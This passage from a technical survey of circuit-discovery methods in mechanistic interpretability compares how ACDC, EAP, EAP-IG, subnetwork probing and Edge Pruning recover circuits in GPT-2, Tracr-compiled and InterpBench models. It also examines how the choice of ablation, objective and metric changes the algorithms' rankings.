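They also compared circuits across nine tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 85% and ran it on all the other tasks. The tasks included three versions of Greater-Than (years, prices and number sequences), naming the country for a capital and the reverse, and hypernymy (naming the category that something belongs to). They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of nodes or edges they share, divided by the number that appear in either.

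Cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly with both node overlap (0.86) and edge overlap (0.83). A linear regression on node overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap didn't improve the fit. But much of that fit comes from the extremes, where, unsurprisingly, circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed.

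Pairs of circuits with similar, intermediate overlap can differ widely in how faithful each circuit is on the other's task. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country have a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have a similar overlap, 0.64, and each circuit was highly faithful on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, which can differ by direction. It showed that the large hypernymy circuit covers many of the others, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as hypernymy and Greater-Than.

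The cross-task results are only indirectly relevant to AUROC, since an algorithm's circuit and its reference are supposed to perform the same task. The within-task results are more relevant. Together with Docstring, they show that an EAP circuit can contain nearly all the right components and not work at all, and that a reference circuit can be a good description of the edges that matter and still fail the task when tested alone. Similarly, when ACDC used logit difference as its objective on Docstring, switching from resample to zero ablation made the circuit's KL divergence five times as large at a fixed threshold but lowered the edge AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.929.

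Overlap can still be useful alongside faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues suspect that one of their hypernymy circuits scored well on faithfulness partly because it omitted components that work against the right answer. They suggest that if a hand-found circuit were complete, overlap with it could measure completeness, meaning whether an algorithm has missed anything important. But they would prefer a measure that doesn't need a reference circuit, because the hand-found circuits may be unreliable.

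## Recovery of circuits built into a model

Circuits found by hand may be incomplete or wrong, so some researchers test discovery algorithms on models whose circuits they chose in advance. They either compile a program into the model's weights or train a model while penalizing it for computing the answer outside the chosen circuit. These circuits are more reliable references than those found by hand, but which edges belong in them still depends on the type of ablation.

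### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each item of a sequence separately becomes an MLP, and one that averages values over selected positions becomes an attention head. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so the variables never overlap.

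Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, SP and HISP on two compiled models. The first, X-Proportion, outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x" at each position. For the input "a", "x", "b", "x", it should output 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. Its first MLP marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks up to the current position. The second model, Reverse, has three layers and outputs a list backwards.

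The reference circuits have 10 edges for X-Proportion and 15 for Reverse. Neither model predicts the next token in ordinary text, so the discovery objective was the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the circuit's output and the correct output. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the dataset to pair each input with a different one, which served as its corrupted prompt. They then varied the ablation used to find the circuits and kept the objective and the reference circuits fixed.

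| Task | Discovery ablation | ACDC, edges | SP, edges | HISP, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, nodes | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion | Resample | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.909 |
| X-Proportion | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| Reverse | Resample | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 0.312 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| Reverse | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 |

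With zero ablation, ACDC recovers both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. With resample ablation, its edge-level AUROC on Reverse is only 0.200. A single circuit with three of the 15 reference edges and no wrong ones would get exactly this score under the pessimistic way of drawing the curve, so ACDC may have found only a few edges, all of them correct.

On Reverse, HISP ranks first with resample ablation and last with zero ablation. This reversal is doubtful because HISP's scores are again identical for both ablations, as they nearly always are on the language-model tasks. ACDC and SP rank in the same order on edges with both ablations. On nodes, SP scores slightly higher than ACDC with resample ablation, and the two tie at 1.000 with zero ablation.

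Edge Pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly when Bhaskar and colleagues ran it with zero ablation in 2024. Taken alone, these results suggest that zero ablation is better for finding circuits, but the language-model tasks suggest the opposite.

### Matching the reference to the ablation

Miller and colleagues found a different explanation in their 2024 re-analysis of X-Proportion. The attention head averages the marks over all positions up to the current one, so it needs each token's position. It gets the positions directly from the input, along the edge that Miller and colleagues call Input to Attn 1.0. The edge also carries the tokens' identities, which the head doesn't use.

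Positions are the same in every prompt, so this signal is constant. Resample ablation leaves it unchanged, but zero ablation deletes it, so the head can no longer select which tokens to average. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

The program determines which edges matter. The table lists every edge between the four parts of the model that do something, treating the head as one unit. (Conmy and colleagues' reference has more edges partly because their graph splits the head into query, key and value.)

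| Edge | What the receiving component uses | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resample ablation | Included by a node-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP | Token identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | Positions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Input to output | Nothing | No | No | Yes |
| MLP to head | Marks for "x" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLP to output | Nothing | No | No | Yes |
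| Head to output | The proportion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Conmy and colleagues' reference circuit contains the edges needed under zero ablation. ACDC with resample ablation correctly removed the positional edge, because it made no difference under that ablation, but this counted as a missed edge in the AUROC. Reversing a list also depends on positions, because each output token comes from the mirrored place in the list.

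SP and HISP have a separate problem in the last column. All four components are necessary, so selecting nodes brings in all six edges, which matches neither reference. This is probably why SP's score with zero ablation is 1.000 for nodes but only 0.829 for edges.

Miller and colleagues therefore replaced the reference with the edges needed under resample ablation. They also adapted SP and HISP to work on edges, which turned SP into Edge-SP and HISP into almost the same calculation as EAP. The algorithms still used resample ablation to search for circuits. All three algorithms then tied, recovering both circuits perfectly.

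This shows that the low scores of 2023 came from a mismatch between the search and the reference, at least for these two models. The three algorithms may still differ in quality. X-Proportion needs only three edges under resample ablation, and the test can't rank the algorithms because they all pass it.

One detail in the 2023 paper doesn't fit this explanation. Conmy and colleagues write that they randomized the positional signals in the corrupted inputs because ACDC would otherwise miss components that depend only on position. With randomized positions, resample ablation would disrupt the head, so the positional edge would matter and the original reference would be right. ACDC should then have scored well with resample ablation, but it didn't. The researchers may have randomized positions only in a separate experiment on individual neurons, which used different code and recovered both circuits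 perfectly.

### Training a model to follow a circuit

Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights. They also store each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, whereas trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits. Their collection, *InterpBench*, has 86 models, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one a simplified IOI circuit.

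The training method, strict interchange intervention training, starts by assigning each component of the known circuit to a component of the new model. The new models have up to four heads per layer, more than most of the programs need, so some heads have no role. Training then minimizes three losses:

1. The behaviour loss compares the model's ordinary output with the correct one.
2. The intervention loss compares the two models after the same replacement. The algorithm takes a component's activation from another input, substitutes it in both the compiled model and the new one, and penalizes any difference between their outputs.
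3. The strictness loss penalizes the new model if replacing a component outside the circuit changes its output.

The strictness loss is

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)\big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for input $b$, and $\mathrm{IntInv}(M,b,s,V)$ is the output of model $M$ on $b$ when component $V$, which is outside the circuit, has the activation it would have on input $s$. An earlier method had only the first two losses. When Gupta and colleagues trained models that way, components outside the circuit still affected the output, so the intended circuit wasn't the whole circuit.

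Both intervention losses use resample ablation, so the ablation is part of the circuit's definition. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a signal that is the same for every input. Such a component passes a resample-ablation test but may fail a zero-ablation test.

Gupta and colleagues checked the 16 models in their main evaluation by replacing one component at a time and measuring how often the output changed. They also ablated everything outside the circuit at once and measured the remaining accuracy. The circuits were fixed, so these checks changed only the ablation used for scoring. The table shows six of the models.

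| Model's task | Largest effect of one outside component: resample | Mean | Zero | Accuracy with everything outside ablated: mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% | 13.1% |
| Share of opening minus share of closing tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Spam detection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Removing consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 82.9% | 52.7% |
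| Abbreviating tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 74.1% | 89.1% |
| Sentiment from emojis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

Resample or mean ablation of a single component outside the circuit has almost no effect, but zero ablation of one such component in the second model changes every output. In the spam detection model, replacing a circuit component with its activation from another input changes every output, but setting it to zero changes none. An algorithm that used zero ablation there could not detect that those components matter.

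The accuracy columns show a second weakness. In the abbreviation model, no single outside component matters, but mean-ablating all of them together lowers accuracy to 74.1%. The strictness loss replaced only one outside component at a time, so the model was not trained to work with several replaced. The proportion model's accuracy is 0% partly because an output counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, its accuracy is 84.1%. When training the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues replaced a random subset of the outside components at once, half of them on average, to discourage the models from using them as backups.

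### InterpBench's ranking

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, node-based SP, Edge-SP, EAP and EAP-IG by edge-level AUROC on the 16 models. They didn't vary the discovery objective or the ablation, and didn't state which ablation the searches used. Resample ablation would match the models' training.

ACDC and both versions of SP used KL divergence as the objective on classification tasks and L2 distance on regression tasks, where the output is a number. EAP and EAP-IG instead used cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) for classification and mean absolute error for regression. The cited version of EAP-IG, from Samuel Marks and colleagues, interpolates activations rather than prompts.

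ACDC performed best, followed closely by EAP-IG and Edge-SP, then node-based SP, with EAP far behind. Gupta and colleagues measured the gaps with the Vargha–Delaney effect size, which is the probability that one algorithm's AUROC on a randomly chosen model exceeds the other's on another randomly chosen model, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither algorithm tends to score higher.

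| Comparison | Effect size in favour of the first | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| ACDC and Edge-SP | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| ACDC and node-based SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC and EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG and Edge-SP | 0.514 | 0.308 |
| EAP-IG and node-based SP | 0.684 | 0.001 |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.889 | 0.0006 |
| Edge-SP and node-based SP | 0.645 | 0.016 |
| Edge-SP and EAP | 0.887 | 0.00003 |
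| Node-based SP and EAP | 0.844 | 0.0002 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than every algorithm except EAP-IG, but the evidence for its lead over Edge-SP is weak. They say they used the Mann–Whitney U-test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 models, an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7 in that test, not the reported 0.028. Their p-values fit a paired test, which compares two algorithms model by model, and the smallest, 0.00003, is the lowest that the paired Wilcoxon test can give with 16 models. So ACDC probably beat Edge-SP fairly consistently but by small margins. A standard correction for the ten comparisons would also lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and the p-value of 0.028 would no longer be significant.

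They also conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference isn't significant. This conclusion is too strong, since 16 models may be too few to detect a modest gap. The ranking also varies by task. On the model that checks whether a token's length is odd or even, every algorithm except EAP beat ACDC.

Node-based SP has the same disadvantage here as on X-Proportion, and Edge-SP scored higher than node-based SP. Some of ACDC's lead over SP therefore comes from SP selecting nodes rather than from its learning a mask.

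EAP's last place may have more to do with its objective. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models and suggest that the cause is training to 100% accuracy on both kinds of intervention. Cross-entropy makes this worse because its gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is $q-1$, where $q$ is the token's probability. If $q$ is 0.999, the gradient is only −0.001, whereas the gradient of a logit difference would be 1. Shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't reorder the edges, but the factor varies between inputs, so the few inputs on which the model is least certain can dominate the average. EAP-IG also takes gradients part of the way towards the corrupted activations, where the model is less certain, which could explain why it did so much better with the same objective. Confirming this would require running EAP on the same models with a different objective,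 which Gupta and colleagues didn't do.

The 2025 leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes scores on InterpBench, and a 2026 study of misranking also used InterpBench models.

### From built-in circuits to pretrained models

Built-in circuits are best suited to finding errors in a comparison. Miller and colleagues could explain the missing edge on X-Proportion because they could read the program and see what the edge carried. Nobody can do that for IOI in GPT-2 small, where an edge could be missing because the algorithm failed, the reference is wrong or the ablations don't match.

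But important and unimportant components are much easier to tell apart in built-in circuits. In the InterpBench model for IOI, replacing a circuit component's activation with its activation from another prompt changes the output on 99% of prompts for the median component. Components outside the circuit change it on at most 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small with the hand-found IOI circuit, and the average was 2.8% inside the circuit and 0.9% outside. Some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first MLP, which the hand analysis didn't study and which changed the output on 99.9% of prompts. An algorithm that recovers built-in circuits may therefore still fail on a model like GPT-2 small, where the effects are small and overlap.

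The InterpBench models are more realistic than compiled ones in some respects. Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks and ablated the components that ACDC had rejected. Across thresholds, the resulting accuracy of the ordinary models correlated at 0.80 with that of the InterpBench models and at 0.57 with that of the compiled ones. But the correlation was 0.86 for models trained without the strictness loss, which don't implement the intended circuits properly. A model can therefore resemble an ordinary one without having a reliable reference circuit. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, whereas a pretrained language model performs many with the same components.

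Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that an algorithm that fails on such small models won't give faithful circuits in large ones. EAP is a counterexample. It came last on InterpBench, but Syed and colleagues had found that it had the highest average AUROC on the hand-found circuits. If EAP failed on InterpBench because the models were trained to near-certainty, the failure may not carry over to pretrained models, which are rarely so certain.

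## Faithfulness at a given circuit size

Researchers can also compare algorithms without a reference circuit. They run each algorithm at several settings and plot the faithfulness of each circuit against its number of edges. One algorithm beats another if its circuits stay closer to the full model at the same number of edges. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on circuit size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark summarizes each curve by an area, whereas earlier studies compared the curves directly. This method avoids errors in the reference circuit, but its rankings still depend on the discovery objective, the evaluation metric and both ablations.

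### What the two axes measure

Counting edges favours algorithms that select edges. For SP and HISP, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the remaining components. This can matter a lot, as in their two-layer induction model. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 of that model are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Head 0.0 helps them by copying each token's identity to the next position.

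In the usual account of induction, head 0.0 feeds only the keys of the two induction heads. This mechanism uses 11 edges: three from the input to head 0.0, four from the input to the queries and values of the induction heads, two from head 0.0 to their keys, and two from the induction heads to the output. Keeping every edge among the same three heads, the input and the output gives 19 edges. Neither count includes the links inside each head. An algorithm that selects nodes can therefore find exactly the right heads and still look less efficient, because its circuit has eight extra edges.

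On Hanna and colleagues' normalized faithfulness scale, a circuit that has no preference between right and wrong answers scores well above 0% on most of their six tasks, not only on Greater-Than. The first two numeric columns below are their measurements for GPT-2 small, in logit difference or probability difference, and the last two follow from the formula.

| Task | Clean prompts | Corrupted prompts | Faithfulness of a circuit with no preference | Share of the model's preference needed for 85% |
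|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | −1% | 85% |
| Gender-Bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 79% | 30% |
| Greater-Than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 36% | 76% |
| Capital-Country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 52% | 69% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 50% | 70% |
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | 25% | 80% |

Gender-Bias is the extreme case. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small gives "she" a slightly higher logit than "he". The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", which makes the logit for "he" much higher than the logit for "she". A circuit that gives both pronouns equal logits is much closer to the model's behavior on the original prompt than to its behavior on the corrupted one, so it scores 79%. A faithfulness of 80% corresponds to a logit difference of only 0.06 on this task, compared with 3.05 on IOI.

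Because the scale is linear, it can't change how two circuits rank on the same task. But Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance, which is much easier on some tasks than on others.

### Zero and resample ablation on induction

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues plotted these curves for ACDC, SP and HISP on induction. They used 40 sequences of 300 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, each with some pair of tokens that appears twice. They measured the KL divergence only where the model has to predict the second token of a repeated pair. All three algorithms used KL divergence as the discovery objective, which matched the metric, KL divergence on held-out text. They then repeated the experiment with a different ablation for both finding and scoring the circuits.

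ACDC did slightly better with either ablation. With zero ablation, its advantage began at about 20 edges. Above that size, for every SP or HISP circuit there was an ACDC circuit at least as good on both axes and better on one. The plots include circuits of up to 120 of the model's 305 edges, so ACDC's lead covers circuits with roughly 7% to 39% of the edges. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1% or 2% of GPT-2 small's edges, which would be only three to six edges in the induction model.

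The lead is weak evidence for ACDC's search method, because the edge count penalizes SP and HISP and the KL objective handicaps HISP.

The core of the circuit was the same under both ablations: with a threshold of 0.5623, ACDC kept heads 0.0, 1.5 and 1.6 each time. All three algorithms generally got a lower loss with zero ablation. This doesn't mean that zero ablation finds better induction circuits, because the ablation used to test the circuits changed too. A circuit that scores well when zeros replace the activations outside it may do worse when activations from another prompt replace them.

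On Docstring, zero ablation instead made ACDC's circuit worse on both axes, but this result comes from a single threshold on one task. Here too, Conmy and colleagues seem to have changed both the ablation used to find the circuit and the one used to score it. Finding out which ablation leads to better circuits would require scoring the circuits found with zero ablation under resample ablation, and vice versa.

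### EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with activation patching, the slow method that both approximate. It replaces the signal on one edge at a time, runs the model and records the change in the output. We call it "exact patching" here because it has no approximation error. For each task, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits of 17 sizes between 30 and 1,000 edges, and tried sizes up to 2,000 if none of these was faithful.

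The algorithms in the table used the task's own measure as their objective, except where KL divergence is noted. All were evaluated on the task's own measure, normalized as above, with resample ablation.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| IOI | Exact patching soon passes 80%, while EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 60% |
| Gender-Bias | Exact patching leads up to about 500 edges; EAP and EAP-IG still exceed 80% |
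| Greater-Than | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 10 points at small sizes |
| Capital-Country | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 20 points at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges, and the other algorithms' circuits do not |
| Hypernymy | EAP falls further behind as circuits grow; at 2,000 edges it is halfway, and EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 100% |

EAP-IG's lead on Capital-Country is large in absolute terms, since 20 points correspond to a logit difference of about 2.6. The result on Gender-Bias is much less informative because, although all three algorithms score well, a circuit that just passes 80% hardly favours either pronoun.

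Exact patching clearly performs best only on IOI. It removes the estimation error, but like EAP it scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, so it can still miss edges that compensate for each other's removal. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC, which takes earlier removals into account, might find better circuits than exact patching, but they did not include it in this comparison.

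#### The missing edge in subject-verb agreement

EAP's failure on subject-verb agreement comes partly from the clean-up after the greedy search, which removes nodes that get no input from the circuit. The search can add a head's outgoing edge long before any of its incoming edges. If the search reaches the requested size before adding an incoming edge, the clean-up removes that head, then any node that depended entirely on it, and so on. At requested sizes of 100 and 200 edges, the clean-up removed EAP's entire circuit. Running an empty circuit is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, so its faithfulness is 0%.

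At a requested size of 1,000 edges, EAP kept 807, EAP-IG kept 916, and EAP-IG with KL divergence kept 970. This difference is too small to explain EAP's failure. Unlike the other algorithms, EAP did not give a high score to the crucial edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, and adding several hundred other edges doesn't make up for its absence.

#### Better scores or a better order

Hanna and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that EAP-IG does better because it estimates the exact effects more accurately. The error in its estimates was generally a little smaller than in EAP's, but not consistently, and the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP's ordering of all edges was closer to that of exact patching, as measured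 by Kendall's rank correlation.

Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few edges with large scores. Kendall correlation counts every pair of edges equally, and in GPT-2 small about 97% of pairs consist of two edges outside the top 500. EAP is thus better at ordering edges that no small circuit would include, but EAP-IG agreed more with exact patching on the 50 or so highest-ranked edges, which determine whether a small circuit works.

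#### Other versions and larger models

The comparison also depends on which version of EAP-IG a researcher uses. Hanna and colleagues' version gave more faithful circuits than the one in AutoCircuit on every task except IOI, but it beat a simple average of the clean and corrupted gradients only on subject-verb agreement. A method reported to narrowly beat "EAP-IG" might not beat another version of it.

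Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and on Pythia-2.8B. EAP-IG outperformed EAP wherever they could see a difference. The complete failure on subject-verb agreement did not recur, but they did not test very small circuits, where it would be most likely. They left out exact patching because it takes too much compute, and scored each circuit on only 100 examples per task.

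### KL divergence or the task's measure as the objective

Hanna and colleagues also ran EAP-IG and exact patching with KL divergence as the discovery objective. They scored the circuits the same way as before, so any change in the curves comes from how the algorithms found them.

On IOI, exact patching was far ahead of EAP and EAP-IG when the objective was logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. A likely reason is that the score on IOI is itself a logit difference, which depends on two tokens. Under KL divergence, an edge also counts as important if it shifts probability between the two names and the rest of the vocabulary. Such an edge takes up space in a circuit of limited size without improving the score.

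On Hypernymy, KL divergence did better. EAP-IG with this objective reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, and neither version of exact patching got that high. Hypernymy is scored by a probability difference, which depends on every logit through the softmax, so KL divergence may match it more closely than it matches a logit difference. The high faithfulness score may be misleading, because Hanna and colleagues suspect that this circuit leaves out negative heads.

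Matching EAP-IG's objective to the metric did not produce the smallest circuits in Hanna and colleagues' study of overlap between tasks. For each task, they needed the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. These circuits all came from exact patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence, and none came from EAP-IG with the task's own metric, even though that version optimized the quantity used to score the circuits. For three additional tasks, they used circuits from EAP-IG with KL divergence that had 300, 200 and 300 edges, all below 1% of the model. Above 100 edges, the requested sizes rose in steps of 100, so a small advantage for either objective wouldn't be visible.

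Gradients help explain this result. When the model already answers a clean prompt confidently, the gradient of a probability difference is small because softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. The objective that gives more useful gradients on EAP-IG's blended prompts varies by task, which is a reason to test both, as Hanna and colleagues did, instead of assuming that the evaluation metric is also the best objective.

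### KL divergence or logit difference as the score

If the circuits stay fixed and only the evaluation metric changes, the curves are mostly similar. On the induction task, Conmy and colleagues found circuits with KL divergence as the objective and then scored them by the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the right token. The plots looked very similar to those scored by KL divergence.

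Very small circuits are the exception in their work. When the algorithms optimized logit difference on IOI, they reached inflated values only in circuits with few edges. A plot of logit difference can therefore be highest where the circuits are least like the model.

#### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, scoring the circuits in several ways. The tasks were Greater-Than, a gendered pronoun task in which "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he", and two versions of IOI, one with a single sentence template and one with 30. They found circuits on one set of prompts and scored them on another, which they call a departure from earlier work, although Conmy and colleagues had already used held-out text for induction. The larger IOI test set has 36,084 prompts.

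All the circuits used resample ablation, and only the evaluation metric changed. The table gives Edge Pruning's rank under each of the four kinds of score.

| Task | KL divergence | Logit or probability difference | Same prediction as the model, or same order of years | Accuracy, or probability difference near the start year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, one template | Similar at low sparsity, ahead at high sparsity | First | First | First |
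| IOI, 30 templates | First by a wide margin | First | First by a wide margin | First |
| Greater-Than | First by a wide margin | First | First | First |
| Gendered pronoun | Similar at low sparsity, slightly ahead at high sparsity | First | First | Similar |

No other algorithm beats Edge Pruning on any of the metrics. Its lead is smaller on the two simpler tasks, where all three algorithms find similarly good circuits if the circuits are large. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that tasks with a single template or a choice between "he" and "she" are simple enough for ACDC, which tests one edge at a time, and EAP, which uses linear estimates, to work well.

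The ranking of ACDC and EAP is less stable across tasks. On IOI with 30 templates, ACDC did much better than EAP on KL divergence. On Greater-Than, EAP did better than ACDC at high sparsity and still did reasonably well when the circuit left out 99.5% of the edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues state that Edge Pruning used KL divergence as its objective, but they don't specify the objectives of the two baselines, ACDC and EAP. EAP can't have used KL divergence, so it probably used the task's own measure. If so, a comparison by KL divergence favours Edge Pruning, and a comparison by logit difference should favour EAP. Edge Pruning did better on both, which suggests that its lead comes from more than a match between objective and metric. ACDC normally uses KL divergence, and if Bhaskar and colleagues kept that default, it had the same objective as Edge Pruning.

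Their test with more prompts gives exact KL values for IOI at a sparsity of about 96.6%, or roughly 1,100 edges.

| Algorithm | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

ACDC and Edge Pruning improve slightly with more prompts, but EAP gets worse, so a shortage of data does not explain EAP's problem on this task. Bhaskar and colleagues give a benchmark of 0.69, the KL divergence of a random choice between the two names. This is the natural logarithm of 2, which is exact only if the full model is certain of the right name. ACDC and EAP both have a higher KL divergence than this benchmark.

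One of the paper's main results is that, on IOI, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 98.8% sparsity that was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8%, which had about 2.65 times as many edges. But in the benchmark, ACDC's KL divergence was around 0.9 at close to 96.8% sparsity, so matching it is a low standard. The values in the table are stronger evidence for Edge Pruning, because its circuit has about a quarter of the divergence of an ACDC circuit of the same size.

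#### Scores that a bad circuit can pass

Bhaskar and colleagues added the extra metrics because some of the usual ones are easy to score well on. On Greater-Than, a circuit that always predicts "99" gets a probability difference close to 1, which is better than the full model's. They also compared the total probability of the ten years after the start year with that of the ten years before it. This score is high when the probability changes sharply at the start year, and a circuit that always predicts "99" would usually score 0.

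Two of their smallest circuits show that the same circuit can score much better on one metric than on another. The Greater-Than circuit, which leaves out 99.77% of the edges, has a probability difference of 0.44 but scores only 0.25 on the stricter measure. The gendered pronoun circuit leaves out 99.79% of the edges and has a logit difference of 0.97, so on average it favours the right pronoun by a factor of about 2.6. However, its accuracy is only 55%, and it makes the same prediction as the full model on 64% of prompts. The average logit difference can be well above zero even when the circuit is wrong on many prompts.

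Accuracy can also hide disagreements. CodeLlama-13B was 82% accurate at evaluating Boolean expressions when given only an instruction, and a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges was 79.25% accurate. But the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of prompts, so it must have corrected some of the model's mistakes and made new ones. Bhaskar and colleagues had no baseline for this model because ACDC would have been too slow, so the result doesn't rank the algorithms.

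They also tested whether a circuit works in the same way as the model instead of only giving a similar output. For each edge $e$ in a circuit $C$ of a model $M$, they compared

$$m_e = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,M\setminus e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_e = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,C\setminus e)$$

where $\setminus e$ means with the edge ablated. On all four tasks, the edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit. Some edges had no effect in the model but a modest one in the circuit, perhaps because the circuit had lost the backup components that would normally compensate. They applied the test only to Edge Pruning's circuits. It would be a useful comparison between algorithms too, since two circuits with the same KL divergence could differ in how closely their edges behave like the model's.

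#### A reversal too small to trust

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does contain a reversal between the two metrics. It follows earlier papers in running a fast algorithm first and a more careful one afterwards. It uses EAP to discard the least promising edges, with a cutoff loose enough that edges with low individual scores can survive. It then rescales the EAP scores and uses them as the starting values for Edge Pruning's masks, so training begins with a rough estimate of which edges matter.

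They tested it on IOI with GPT-2 small, at one sparsity of about 94%.

| Algorithm | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | Not reported | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

Edge Pruning leads by logit difference and the hybrid leads by KL divergence. Both columns evaluate the same circuits, so only the metric differs. This meets the definition of a rank reversal, but the KL difference is only 0.002. Sparsity can vary by half a percentage point in either direction, or about 160 edges in a circuit of some 1,950, and this alone could account for the gap. Gu and colleagues also warn that a different sample of prompts might change the results slightly. Their text describes the hybrid as slightly less faithful than Edge Pruning on both metrics, which contradicts their KL figures.

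Both of these algorithms optimized a divergence from the full model's output, so KL divergence is the matched metric for them. EAP used a loss based on logits and has no KL value in the table. It looks fairly close to Edge Pruning on logit difference, reaching about 90% of its value with a tiny fraction of the compute. But on a similar version of IOI, Bhaskar and colleagues found a KL divergence of 3.47 for EAP and 0.25 for Edge Pruning. EAP's circuits there were smaller, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that including EAP's KL value in the table could have changed how close it appears.

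The hybrid's clearest advantage is speed, since it took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and scored nearly the same. Gu and colleagues also report that it kept four S-Inhibition heads from the hand-found IOI circuit (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), some of which EAP alone lost at high sparsity. This agrees with Syed and colleagues' finding that EAP gives weak scores to the earlier steps of the circuit. But the study covers only one task, one model and one circuit size, so it can't show whether the hybrid's curve stays close to Edge Pruning's elsewhere.

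### Newer algorithms and shared software

Recent software makes it easier to run many algorithms on the same task, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a library with 13 discovery algorithms. They have tested six of them (EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and three newer ones) on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model families.

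EAP-GP is the newer algorithm most similar to EAP-IG. Both average gradients along a path from one prompt to the other, but EAP-GP chooses each step by following the model's own gradient, because the straight line that EAP-IG uses may pass through regions where the gradient is nearly zero. EAP-GP needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. IBCircuit learns masks, as SP does, but its loss function combines task performance with a penalty on the amount of information that passes through the circuit. CD-T uses no gradients. It splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows the relevant part forward through the model.

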